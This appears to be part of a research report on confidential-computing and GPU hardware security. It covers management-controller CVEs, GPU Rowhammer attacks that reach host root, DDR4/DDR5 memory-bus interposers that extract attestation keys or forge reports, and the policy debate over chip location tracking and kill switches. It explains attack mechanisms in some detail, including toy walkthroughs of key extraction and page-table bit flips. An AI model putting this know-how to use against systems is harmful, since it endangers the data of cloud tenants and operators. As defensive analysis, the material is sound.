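GPU-CC relies on firmware inside the GPU, and separate controllers on the server can restart that GPU or update its firmware. The GPU firmware and the controllers' software have more authority than any customer's program, so a flaw in either can affect everyone on the machine, whether or not they use confidential computing. To exploit some of these flaws, an attacker needs administrator rights on a management controller. For others, an attacker only needs to run an ordinary program on the GPU, and a few can be exploited without any account.

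### Who can reach which controller

NVIDIA sells boards with eight connected GPUs, called HGX, which other companies build into servers. It also sells complete servers, called DGX. Each of these servers runs several layers of privileged software.

| Software | Task | Who can normally send it input |
|---|---|---|
| GPU boot firmware (vBIOS) | Sets up the GPU when it starts | The driver, and administrators who install new versions |
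| GSP firmware | Manages the GPU while it runs | The kernel driver |
| Kernel driver | Allocates GPU memory and separates programs | Any program that uses the GPU, and the GPU itself |
| HGX Management Controller (HMC) | Monitors and updates the eight-GPU board | The BMC |
| BMC | Manages the whole server | Administrators on the management network, and the host |

A program on the GPU can use only the memory addresses that the kernel driver has set up for it, as Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPUBreach*. On a workstation, or a server that several customers share through containers, this driver runs in the host's operating system, so a flaw in it could give an attacker the whole machine. With GPU-CC, the driver runs inside the insurer's VM, and the same flaw could give the attacker only that VM.

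The baseboard management controller (BMC) has its own connection to the GPU that bypasses the CPU and the driver. Administrators can use this connection to check a GPU's memory settings, for example, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

### Two flaws in the eight-GPU boards

In March 2025, NVIDIA disclosed two flaws it had found in its eight-GPU Hopper boards. The more serious one let someone with administrator rights on the baseboard management controller (BMC) become an administrator on the HGX management controller (HMC). According to NVIDIA's description, reproduced in GCVE's public vulnerability database entry *CVE-2024-0114* (2025), this could lead to code execution, data theft, tampering or loss of service. NVIDIA rated its severity 8.1 (high).

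The flaw gives a BMC administrator control of the HMC, a second computer that sits closer to the GPUs. It doesn't help an attacker who only wants to cause an outage, because a BMC administrator can already switch the server off. In the insurer's case, the cloud company is the BMC's administrator, so it could use this flaw without first exploiting another. NVIDIA says that GPU-CC restricts what the BMC can learn from the GPU, but doesn't say in its description of the flaw whether control of the HMC gets around that restriction.

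The second flaw is in the vBIOS. GCVE's *CVE-2024-0141* (2025) describes how a tenant with access to a GPU could cause a loss of service by writing to a setting that NVIDIA does not support. NVIDIA lists no effect on the confidentiality or integrity of data. A cloud company has more reason to worry than the insurer does, since one customer could disable hardware that the company rents to others.

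heise's *Various attacks on Nvidia's Hopper AI architecture conceivable* reports that version 1.6.0 of the HGX software fixes both flaws and that nobody had reported attacks. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation of either. NVIDIA released a further update for the HMC and BMC in its DGX and HGX products that September, as NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) announced.

### What "network" means in a severity score

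NVIDIA's ratings of the vBIOS and HMC flaws are misleading about the attacker's position. The vBIOS flaw is rated as a network attack but requires a tenant's access to the GPU. The HMC flaw is rated as a local attack but requires administrator rights on the BMC, which administrators normally log in to over a network.

The usual scoring system, CVSS, records the route of an attack separately from the privileges it requires. Version 3.1 estimates how easy a flaw is to exploit by multiplying 8.22 by four numbers. For the vBIOS flaw, these are 0.85 for a network route, 0.77 for low complexity, 0.5 for high privileges and 0.85 for needing no action by a victim, which gives 2.3. If the attacker needed no privileges, the third number would be 0.85 and the result would be 3.9, the maximum. The HMC flaw has the same numbers as the vBIOS flaw except for the first, which is 0.55 for a local route, so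 its result is 1.5.

A flaw is remotely exploitable in the strict sense only if its score lists a network route and no required privileges. Even then, the attacker must be able to reach the vulnerable service. That depends on how the operator has set up the network, which the score does not measure.

### Management controllers open to the network

BMCs provide the clearest route from network access to control of a GPU server, because they have to accept connections from a distance.

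In January 2024, NVIDIA fixed a flaw of this kind, CVE-2023-31029, in the service that lets an administrator view a DGX A100 server's screen and use its keyboard remotely. According to NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2024), an attacker who had not logged in could send this service a specially made network packet and cause a stack overflow, in which a program copies more data into an area of the stack than the area can hold. If the program has reserved 8 slots and the packet fills 10, the last two values overwrite whatever comes next, which may be the address where the program should continue. An attacker who controls that address may be able to run their own code on the BMC.

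There is also evidence that attackers have exploited CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC, BMC software that AMI supplies to many server makers. The security firm Eclypsium disclosed in March 2025 that an attacker who can reach the BMC's management interface can bypass the login and act as an administrator. It confirmed the flaw on servers from HPE, Asus and ASRock Rack. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in June 2025 but gave no details of the attacks.

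An attacker who takes over a BMC can restart the server, boot it from a different disk and often replace its boot firmware. Fabricked and Mior require modified boot firmware, and the researchers who extracted the root seeds of AMD's Milan chips installed theirs through a BMC. A BMC flaw can therefore put an outsider in the position of a hostile cloud company. If the insurer's processor has no unpatched flaw, the confidential VM should still keep the model secret, but the attacker can shut the VM down.

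Operators can greatly reduce this risk by putting BMCs on a separate management network, which an attacker would have to break into first. An attacker who did so could in principle move from the BMC to the HMC through CVE-2024-0114, but nobody has publicly demonstrated this.

### How repeated reads flip bits in GPU memory

Rowhammer exploits a physical weakness of memory chips, so it needs no flaw in firmware or software. These chips store each bit as a small electrical charge, and each time a chip opens a row for reading, the neighbouring rows lose a little charge. The chip restores the charge in every row at least once every 32 milliseconds, so an attacker has to flip a bit within that time.

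Memory makers added a defence that detects rows with unusually many reads and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a few rows at once, about 16 on these cards. Attackers therefore mix in reads of many decoy rows until the defence stops tracking the row used in the attack.

The decoys use up time, so the early GPU attacks opened the important row only about once every 1.9 microseconds, or roughly 16,800 times in 32 milliseconds. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many times a row had to be opened before the first bit flipped. The lowest counts on four cards were between 12,300 and 15,800, so the early attacks barely exceeded the minimum and flipped very few bits.

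*GPUHammer* (2025) reported the first Rowhammer bit flips on an NVIDIA GPU. The researchers found eight on an RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out, and none on an A100 or a laptop RTX 3080. They used the flips to change the weights of AI models and reduce their accuracy. Such random damage doesn't give the attacker access to anyone's data.

### From one flipped bit to all of the GPU's memory

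Three attacks published in 2026, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, use Rowhammer to flip bits in the GPU's page tables, which serve the same purpose as a processor's. NVIDIA's GPUs store these tables in the same memory chips as programs' data, which exposes them to Rowhammer.

Suppose an entry in the attacker's own page table points to physical page 18, which is 10010 in binary. The attacker flips the second bit from the left, which changes the number to 11010, or 26, and gives the attacker's program access to page 26. If the driver has stored another of the attacker's page tables there, the program can edit that table like ordinary data. It can then add entries that point to any page, and so read or change everything in the GPU's memory.

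The hard part is getting the driver to place page tables on a page with a weak bit. GPUBreach found that the driver first puts all page tables in a region far from any program's data, and takes a new region from the general pool only when the first is full. Filling the first region by ordinary means would take about 256 gigabytes of memory, more than the card has. GPUBreach reduced this to 1 gigabyte by using smaller pages. The attack uses a timing difference to detect when the driver is about to create a new region, then releases the page with the weak bit so that the driver will use it.

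They tested the result on an RTX A6000 that several programs took turns using. In 44 of 1,000 attempts, they recovered a complete secret key from NVIDIA's library for post-quantum cryptography, even though the key stayed in memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds. They also copied the weights of a language model from a running server. If the insurer shared a GPU with a stranger and did not use GPU-CC, its fine-tuned model would be exposed in the same way.

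In another test, the researchers replaced a single instruction in NVIDIA's standard mathematics library. The accuracy of five image-recognition models fell from 57–80% to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%. Checking the models' weights would not reveal the change, because it was in code that users can't normally inspect.

### From the GPU to the host

An entry in a GPU page table also has a field that shows whether the page is in the GPU's memory or the host's, so an attacker who can write these entries can point the GPU at host memory. If the server has no active IOMMU, the unit that restricts devices' access to memory, the attacker can then read and change all of the host's memory. GDDRHammer and GeForge take control of the host this way, so they need the IOMMU to be off. That is the default in BIOS settings, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack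 Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reverses the requirement by saying that GeForge works "even when" the IOMMU is disabled.

GPUBreach also works with the IOMMU on, which limits the GPU to the parts of host memory that the driver has set aside for communication, such as the queue in which the GSP leaves messages. The driver copied each message into a buffer with room for 16 blocks, but did not check the block count given in the message. When the researchers changed that count to 17, the last block overwrote the pointers stored just after the buffer. They used those pointers to write to an address of their choice in the kernel's memory and changed their program's user ID to root's.

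They found dozens of other places where the driver used values from the GPU without checking them. NVIDIA wrote the driver assuming that only its own firmware could write to these buffers. The Linux handler exploited in WeSee relied on a similar assumption about the host.

University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* says that the whole compromise takes under 20 seconds. That excludes the search for a usable bit flip, which took over 20 hours on the same model of card with the early hammering method. The attacker must also have learned certain kernel addresses through another leak. The driver flaw depends less on the card. The team confirmed it on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card, where they simulated the flips because they could not cause real ones.

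In all three cases, the attacker has to run a program on the GPU but doesn't need administrator rights. The attacker could be a tenant who shares the card, or someone whose program another person downloads and runs on their workstation. A person who can only send questions to the insurer's model can't choose which memory rows the GPU reads, so these attacks can't be exploited remotely in the strict sense.

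### Error correction and GPUThor

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised customers to enable error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the GPU can repair damaged data. The code on these cards can correct one flipped bit in a 16-byte block and detect two. A simplified version stores each bit four times, so the only valid patterns are 0000 and 1111. If one bit of 0000 flips, the result might be 0001, which is closer to 0000 than to 1111, so the GPU restores 0000. If two bits flip, the result might be 0011, which is equally close to both, so the GPU can only report an error. If three bits flip, the result might be 0111, which is closer to 1111, so the GPU changes the data to 1111 without detecting the mistake.

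Error-correcting code (ECC) stopped the three page-table attacks because they produced so few bit flips that two or three almost never fell in the same block. ECC slows these cards by up to 10% and uses about 6% of their memory. GPUBreach reports that two cloud companies left it off by default.

GPUThor, which a Toronto team published in August 2026, produces far more bit flips. The GPU merges repeated reads of a row if they come from the same group of threads, which had weakened earlier attempts to concentrate on one row. The chip's defence also acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals. The team spread the reads over several groups and adapted the pattern to the defence, which let them open the row they were concentrating on up to 110,000 times in 32 milliseconds.

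| Attack on the RTX A6000, with ECC off | Average flips per memory bank |
|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 2.0 |
| GeForge | 2.2 |
| GPUBreach | 5.6 |
| GDDRHammer | 94.8 |
| GPUThor | 14,311 |

With ECC on, four banks of the A6000 produced 94 errors that the GPU could detect but not repair, and one triple bit flip that it repaired wrongly. Lin and colleagues used the triple flip to become root on the host, even with the IOMMU on. They also exploited the detected errors, since the attack takes less than a millisecond and the driver takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the programs on the GPU after such an error. This method gave them root only with the IOMMU off.

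Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the attack took under two minutes. The more alarming result, root access despite both ECC and the IOMMU, depends on a single triple flip on a single card. It shows that the two defences together can fail, but gives little idea of how often an attacker would succeed on other cards. The researchers showed root access with ECC on only on the A6000, because the cloud provider that rented them the other three vulnerable models did not let them switch ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* nevertheless says that the attack gives root on all four models with ECC on.

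Causing an outage is much easier. Each error that the GPU can't repair forces a reset, and the A6000 had about one such error per hour. With a typical recovery time for cloud servers, this would cause about 5.5 hours of downtime a day. After the ninth such error in one bank, the card also reports itself as defective, which a dishonest owner could use to claim a free replacement.

No driver update can remove the underlying weakness. According to NVIDIA's August 2026 notice, as summarised by the research computing consortium OSG (2026), ECC is not a complete defence on its own. NVIDIA recommends combining it with the IOMMU, watching for unusual numbers of memory errors and using data-centre products where security matters most. The last recommendation assumes that those products resist Rowhammer better.

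### Cards that resisted

The published tests mostly support that assumption, though they cover few data-centre models.

| Card | Memory type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 | GDDR6 | About 73,000, 75,000 and 378,000 flips per gigabyte with ECC off |
| RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | About 114,000 flips per gigabyte with ECC off; root on the host with ECC on |
| RTX 3060 | GDDR6 | 1,171 flips in total, with GeForge |
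| RTX 3080 (laptop) | GDDR6 | No flips |
| A10, L4, L40 and Ada-generation workstation cards | GDDR6 | No flips |
| RTX 4090 | GDDR6X | No flips |
| A30 and A100 | HBM2 and HBM2e | No flips |

GDDR chips sit beside the GPU on the card, while HBM, which most large AI servers use, is stacked inside the GPU's package. But memory type doesn't explain all the results. The A10 has the same GPU design and GDDR6 memory as the A6000, yet it showed no bit flips. Lin and colleagues suspect that the built-in defences differ between memory chips. They also tested only 1 gigabyte of memory on each card that resisted, so a different pattern might still work.

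Hopper and Blackwell data-centre GPUs also turn on error correction automatically if their memory chips have it built in. From the A100 onwards, server GPUs can confine an unrepairable error to the program that triggered it, so one tenant can't easily crash the others. Neither measure would stop a triple flip, because these GPUs use a code that corrects one error and detects two. The same kind of attack could therefore work on HBM if someone found a way to flip enough bits. None of these tests included an H100, and NVIDIA's earlier Rowhammer notice listed Hopper and Blackwell among the generations that may be affected.

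The effect of GPU-CC on these attacks is also untested, and GPUBreach lists it as unknown. On the H100, GPU-CC assigns each GPU to a single VM, so another tenant could not run a hammering program on the insurer's card. The insurer might still run one by accident, for instance as part of a downloaded library. Because the driver runs inside the confidential VM, a successful attack would presumably give that program control of the VM's kernel and access to the decrypted model and health records.

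## Memory-bus interposers and forged GPU attestation

An attacker who can open a server can insert a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot to record or disturb the traffic between processor and memory. Interposer attacks require physical access, so they don't show that TEEs can be exploited remotely. They matter because the insurer's cloud company has that access, as does anyone who holds a chip that a governance feature is meant to restrict.

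Researchers published four such attacks between September 2025 and September 2026. All four also require control of the host.

| Attack | Memory generation | What the interposer does | Cost of parts | Products affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records traffic | Under $1,000 | SGX |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | About $50 | SGX, SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Records traffic | Under $1,000 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |
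| DDRop | DDR5 | Discards writes | $159 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |

The costs are the researchers' own figures. DDRop's leaves out development and the labour of assembly.

### Why servers gave up freshness

Memory is fresh if every read returns the last value written. Intel's first SGX processors, made for desktops and laptops, guaranteed this for enclaves. They kept a counter for each block of enclave memory and used it in the encryption, so the same value produced different ciphertext after each write. A tree of checksums protected the counters, and the top of the tree stayed on the chip. If a block's counter was 8 and an attacker put back the ciphertext from write 7, the check failed.

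Counters and checksums take up memory, and each write has to update several levels of the tree. This overhead was acceptable for a small protected area, but *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) reports that Intel gave up these protections to raise the limit from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte for servers. AMD's server memory encryption doesn't guarantee freshness either. According to TechRadar, the Battering RAM researchers consider this a deliberate choice in favour of scale.

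Because the encryption is deterministic, an attacker with an interposer can tell when a value repeats just by recording memory traffic. The attacker can also interfere with that traffic to make the processor read an old value, which still decrypts correctly.

### Passive reading with WireTap and TEE.fail

Processors do not encrypt memory addresses, so in 2020 Lee, Jung and colleagues were able to record which addresses an enclave used (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*). Chuang and colleagues cite that paper for the estimate that a memory interposition setup costs around $170,000. Projects that relied on TEEs often argued that such attacks needed a laboratory and expensive equipment.

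WireTap, an attack by researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, refuted that argument. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes how they extracted an SGX attestation key with an interposer built from second-hand electronics. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, the extraction took less than 45 minutes, and Intel's own verification software accepted the forged reports. The team demonstrated the attack against four blockchain networks. They used a forged report to join the test network of one, Secret Network, and received the secret seed that its members share.

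WireTap worked only on servers with DDR4 memory. On 22 October 2025, the instrument maker Keysight (2025) wrote that neither WireTap nor Battering RAM directly applied to DDR5 or to TDX. Six days later, members of the WireTap team published TEE.fail, which reads DDR5 and breaks TDX. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as the affected platforms.

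Chuang and colleagues built their interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons, and recorded its signals with outdated logic analysers. The equipment could observe only one memory channel, but an Intel server needs at least eight modules, or 16 channels, to run SGX or TDX. They worked out which addresses used the observed channel and changed the host's kernel to place the enclave's data there. They also forced the data out of the processor's caches, so it had to cross the bus, and controlled the enclave's execution precisely enough to record at the right moment.

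### From repeated ciphertext to a signing key

The main target was an Intel enclave that certifies the attestation keys for both SGX and TDX. Each time it signs, it chooses a new random number, which must stay secret. In a toy version, the signature is this number plus the product of the message and the key. If the random number is 2,718, the message is 5 and the key is 613, the signature is 2,718 + 5 × 613 = 5,783. Many pairs of random number and key fit the public values 5 and 5,783, but an attacker who learns that the random number was 2,718 can calculate that the key is (5,783 − 2,718) ÷ 5 = 613. The real scheme, ECDSA, uses a different formula, but an attacker who learns the random number can still calculate the key.

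The enclave also uses the random number in a long calculation. To save time, it works through the number a few bits at a time and looks up a prepared result for each group in a table. Suppose the toy version works through one decimal digit at a time, using a table of ten entries. The entries are not secret, so the attacker can build a dictionary matching each entry to its ciphertext, with C for entry 1, H for 2, Q for 7 and T for 8. If the interposer then records H, Q, C and T as the program fetches entries, the attacker learns that the number is 2718 without decrypting anything.

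Chuang and colleagues needed only one signature to extract the real key from a machine that Intel's attestation listed as fully up to date. They then used it to certify their own attestation keys, which let them sign SGX or TDX reports on any computer. Foreshadow and SGAxe had also exposed Intel's attestation keys, but through processor flaws that Intel could fix with microcode. For this attack, Intel told the researchers that no microcode update could change the memory encryption engine.

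Chuang and colleagues also read a private key directly from a Secret Network enclave, without attacking attestation, and used it to obtain the network's master key. Better protection for Intel's signing enclaves would not have prevented this. On an AMD Zen 5 server, they extracted signing keys from OpenSSL inside a confidential VM, even though the code was constant-time and ciphertext hiding was on. Ciphertext hiding only stops software from reading the ciphertext, which still crosses the memory bus.

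### A GPU report from another computer

Chuang and colleagues next attacked two applications built with dstack, a toolkit from Phala for running containers in TDX. One application hosts Jupyter notebooks (documents that contain runnable code), and the other lets users chat with a language model. The researchers took a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own. Both applications passed the NVIDIA check while running without TEE protection.

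The attack worked without breaking the GPU or stealing a key from it. NVIDIA's signature shows that a genuine, correctly configured GPU exists somewhere. The customer relies on software inside the VM, and therefore on the processor's attestation, to know that this GPU is the one attached to the VM. An attacker who forges that attestation controls what the customer learns about the GPU. A random number from the verifier doesn't prevent the fraud, because the attacker can forward it to the borrowed GPU and return a fresh report.

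In the insurer's case, the cloud company would sign a TDX report showing the expected measurement and add a report from any H100 in confidential mode. The insurer would then send its model key to an unprotected server. According to The Hacker News, the attacker could also return false results while attestation appeared to succeed, but there was no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

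GPU attestation therefore depends on the security of the processor's TEE. Even if NVIDIA fixed every flaw in its firmware, an attacker with a valid Intel attestation key could still defraud customers in this way.

### Active interference with Battering RAM

Battering RAM builds on BadRAM, a 2024 attack that used $10 of equipment to make two addresses lead to the same memory. Intel and AMD responded by having the server check for such duplicates at startup. For Battering RAM, researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built an interposer that behaves normally at startup and redirects addresses only after the attacker flips a switch (The Hacker News, 2025).

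Suppose page 40 belongs to an enclave and the host is allowed to write to page 72. The processor checks requests for page 40 as usual, but the interposer sends them to page 72. The host can therefore choose which ciphertext the processor gets.

On SGX, the researchers replayed a victim's ciphertext into their own enclave, which decrypted it. According to Intel, this gave them arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory. On SEV-SNP, they recorded the encrypted launch measurement of a legitimate VM and replayed it while a backdoored VM was starting, so the PSP attested the backdoored VM as the legitimate one. Fabricked later produced the same forgery without an interposer.

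### DDRop and the missing write

DDR5 sends commands to memory in a different format, which makes this kind of redirection impractical. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that DDRop is the first active interposer attack to work on DDR5.

A DDR5 module checks each command for transmission errors. DDRop's interposer corrupts a write command, so the module discards it and raises an alert. The interposer then suppresses the alert, and the processor continues as if the write had succeeded, although memory still holds the old value. CacheWarp also brought back old values by discarding writes, but it did so inside the processor, where AMD could stop it with microcode.

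De Meulemeester and colleagues used the missing writes to take over TDX's page tables. Trusted firmware manages and encrypts these tables. When the host supplies a page for a new table, the firmware first fills it with empty entries. The attacker prepares that page in advance so that its old ciphertext will decrypt to useful entries, such as "address 7 leads to physical page 90". DDRop drops the firmware's writes, so the old ciphertext remains. The attacker's own VM can then reach page 90, or any other page in the server, and the method works every time.

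The attacker's next step depends on how TDX checks memory. In the default mode, called logical integrity, the attacker can corrupt another VM's control data. That data uses a different key, but as in Fabricked, a few random changes are usually enough to switch on debug mode. The host can then copy the victim's memory and restore the original data, leaving the victim's attestation status unchanged. In the insurer's case, the host could copy the decrypted model.

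The optional cryptographic integrity mode blocks this attack by detecting changes made with another VM's key. It doesn't stop attackers from altering the launch measurement of their own VM, because those changes use the right key, so a VM with a backdoor could still pass as the insurer's. The effect on SEV-SNP is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

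The interposer is also harder to notice than earlier ones. Passive DDR5 equipment was bulky and had to slow the memory bus, whereas DDRop runs at full speed. Someone can install it in minutes, and the rest of the attack runs in software.

### The dispute over scope

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations for TEE.fail, because SEV-SNP's threat model excludes physical attacks. Intel said that TEE.fail did not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. Both companies also said that DDRop is out of scope. Chutes, which sells GPU computing, says that NVIDIA's threat model also excludes interposers on the wiring between GPUs.

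The researchers answer that confidential computing is sold as protection from the cloud provider, whose staff can open the servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that a contractor could install the device, someone could plant it during shipping, or a government could compel access. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, agrees that enclaves are supposed to withstand physical access. The security researcher HD Moore, quoted in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), was surprised that the vendors treat physical access as "somehow out of scope when it's the entire point".

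The vendors document the exclusion of physical attacks, and a reader commenting on Schneier's post makes a fair case for it. TEEs still protect against malicious software on the same machine, and full physical protection would need tamper-resistant hardware like that in dedicated key-storage modules. But many services built on TEEs promise more than the vendors do. According to the article that quotes Moore, more than a dozen organisations gave confusing, misleading or false assurances. The mismatch is greatest in blockchain networks that anyone can join from any location, because an attacker may own the server and keep it at home.

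Software can sometimes carry out attacks that once required physical access. In August 2026, researchers from Birmingham and Durham showed that privileged software can create duplicate addresses on some consumer memory modules by rewriting their configuration chip. Earlier versions of the attack required opening the machine. Help Net Security's *Windows 11's strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver* (2026) reports that the attack broke the strongest isolation in Windows 11. It did not target SGX, TDX or SEV-SNP, and it requires administrator rights, so it isn't remotely exploitable in the strict sense.

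### Proposed defences

The most complete remedy would be memory encryption that provides freshness and never repeats its output, but this requires new processors and a way to make it fast enough for terabytes of memory. Until then, developers can make sensitive data look different at each write. One proposal, quoted in a comment under Schneier's post, places a 64-bit counter with a random starting value beside every 64 bits of data, which doubles the space the data takes up. The counter would disrupt the dictionary that TEE.fail relied on, but it wouldn't stop DDRop, which works without recognising any values.

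Intel recommended using cryptographic integrity, where the processor supports it, to defend against Battering RAM. The insurer should prefer it to the default mode because it blocks DDRop's attack on a running VM, but it can't be the only defence because DDRop also forged a measurement.

Startup checks can catch a device or module that misbehaves from the beginning, so they should help against the software attack on configuration chips, which has to restart the machine with the false settings in place. They did not catch Battering RAM, which becomes active only after startup. A check for an unusually slow memory bus might reveal TEE.fail's equipment but would miss DDRop.

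The remaining defence is to control who can touch the server. The WireTap researchers advised networks not to accept arbitrary machines as trusted members. BuilderNet, an Ethereum project that Chuang and colleagues attacked in their tests, already admits only operators in approved cloud environments. Other projects have begun to require proof that a server is in a secure data centre, or to accept only listed processors known to be in one. A list is stricter because it makes a key stolen from a processor in someone's home useless, but it fails if an attacker has already extracted a key from a listed processor.

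Proof of location helps a customer who trusts the data centre's operator but fears that a report comes from somewhere else. It would help the insurer little, because the insurer suspects the operator.

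## Does every governance feature enlarge the remotely exploitable attack surface?

Some blockchain projects ask for proof of a server's location to keep out machines that could be using stolen keys. US lawmakers want similar proof for exported AI chips, to find out whether smugglers have taken them to China. Location checks are governance features, as are expiring licences and commands that switch a chip off. Critics object that such features give hackers a new way in. The broadest version of this objection is that every hardware feature added for AI governance enlarges the remotely exploitable attack surface.

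### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* is the best-known statement of the objection. The company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote it in August 2025, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). He calls built-in kill switches, which would let someone else disable a chip, "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He argues that good security has several layers so that no single flaw can shut down a system, whereas a kill switch is a single point of failure and, in hardware, would also be permanent.

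Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption chip that gave the US government access through stored copies of its keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, but the most famous one, published by the cryptographer Matt Blaze in 1994, let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. That flaw did not let strangers read other people's messages, so it is better evidence that owners can evade such controls than that hackers can abuse them.

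Reber's objection is also narrower than the broad claim. He objects to controls built into the hardware that work without the owner's knowledge or consent. He accepts functions such as "find my phone" because they are optional software that the user controls.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law extends the objection to location tracking, warning that it could create new vulnerabilities in US chips. Unmitigated Risk explains the underlying reasoning from a practitioner's perspective, though it discusses TEEs, not governance. Older security hardware, such as a smart card, was a separate device with a visible boundary. Moving the same functions into a processor with billions of transistors and frequently updated microcode makes the attack surface much larger.

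NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the argument. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the company published its statement in English and Chinese the week after Chinese regulators summoned it over suspected tracking functions in its H20 chips. NVIDIA therefore had to reassure Chinese customers while opposing a tracking requirement in Washington. Sales of less advanced chips to the region still brought in $2.4 billion in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. NVIDIA's commercial interest doesn't make Reber wrong, but it is a reason to check his argument against the technical record.

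### What the Chip Security Act would require

Supporters of location checks reply that they don't want kill switches either. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law points to another provision, which would have the Commerce Department study whether chips need further mechanisms, including ones that slow a chip down or disable it. The bill would not have required a kill switch, but the study could have led to a later proposal for one.

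The requirement has become looser. The original text, in the Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on the chips themselves before export. In March 2026, a House committee voted 42–0 for a version that did not force companies to build in location tracking or remote disabling. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) adds that this version accepted existing business practices as security mechanisms. An amendment to the annual defence bill, published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, gave Commerce a year to require a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern. The amendment does not specify whether the mechanism must be hardware or software.

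By November, the Senate's version of the defence bill contained the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Unnamed people told Eastland that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to include it in the final bill. Eastland describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has done so every year for half a century, so the Act was likely to become law.

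### NVIDIA's own location software

On 30 November 2026, three days before that agreement, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software helps them show US export officials which GPUs they have and where. NVIDIA says the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

NVIDIA first described the software as an opt-in service that customers install themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* then reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol if they wanted official partner status. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes a server seller who would readily adopt the software if it helped his customers get approval for GPUs.

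The software's agent, a small program on each server, collects readings such as temperature, errors and power use and sends them to NVIDIA's cloud service. It also collects the GPU's signed attestation evidence, which NVIDIA's remote service checks daily or on demand. NVIDIA describes the agent as read-only, meaning it doesn't change the server's settings, and has published its source code. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA estimates the location from these readings and network delays.

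The signed check works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation, and NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* limits it to systems that are not in confidential computing mode. The insurer's H100 in GPU-CC mode meets neither condition, so the insurer's cloud company could report the GPU through the agent but could not provide the signed evidence.

Fleet Intelligence meets most of Reber's conditions, since it is visible software and has no function for disabling a chip, but it is no longer optional for the affected neoclouds. NVIDIA evidently considers the added risk acceptable, but that doesn't show the risk is zero.

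### Four links in the claim

The objection combines four claims, and a feature makes a remote attack worthwhile only if all of them hold:

- The feature adds an interface through which someone can send input or observe behaviour.
- An attacker with network access only can reach that interface.
- The interface has a flaw the attacker can exploit.
- Exploiting the flaw gives the attacker something they did not already have.

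Fleet Intelligence adds interfaces. Its agent reads data from the GPU and exchanges messages with NVIDIA, and NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence Agent* documentation also lists an HTTP interface. Whether an outsider can reach any of these depends on the server's network settings. If the agent only makes outbound connections to NVIDIA, an outsider can't contact it directly and would have to take over NVIDIA's service, interfere with the connection or tamper with the agent's updates.

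The value of a flaw also depends on who finds it. Someone with only network access would gain a lot by taking over the agent, because it runs on the server, but the cloud company's administrators would gain almost nothing because they already control the host.

### The attacks by starting position

The attacks described so far give an idea of how often an outsider can exploit a flaw. The table lists each attack under the weakest attacker position from which researchers demonstrated its main result.

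| Attacker position | Attack | Gain | Fix or main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network access only | CVE-2023-31029 and CVE-2024-54085 | Control of the BMC | Firmware updates; a separate management network |
| Tenant or ordinary program | Foreshadow-NG, Downfall, Transient Scheduler Attacks | Data that other programs or VMs left in the processor | Microcode and system updates; newer chips |
| Tenant or ordinary program | GPUHammer, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer, GeForge, GPUThor | Damaged models; in later attacks, GPU memory and control of the host | Error correction with the IOMMU; no complete fix |
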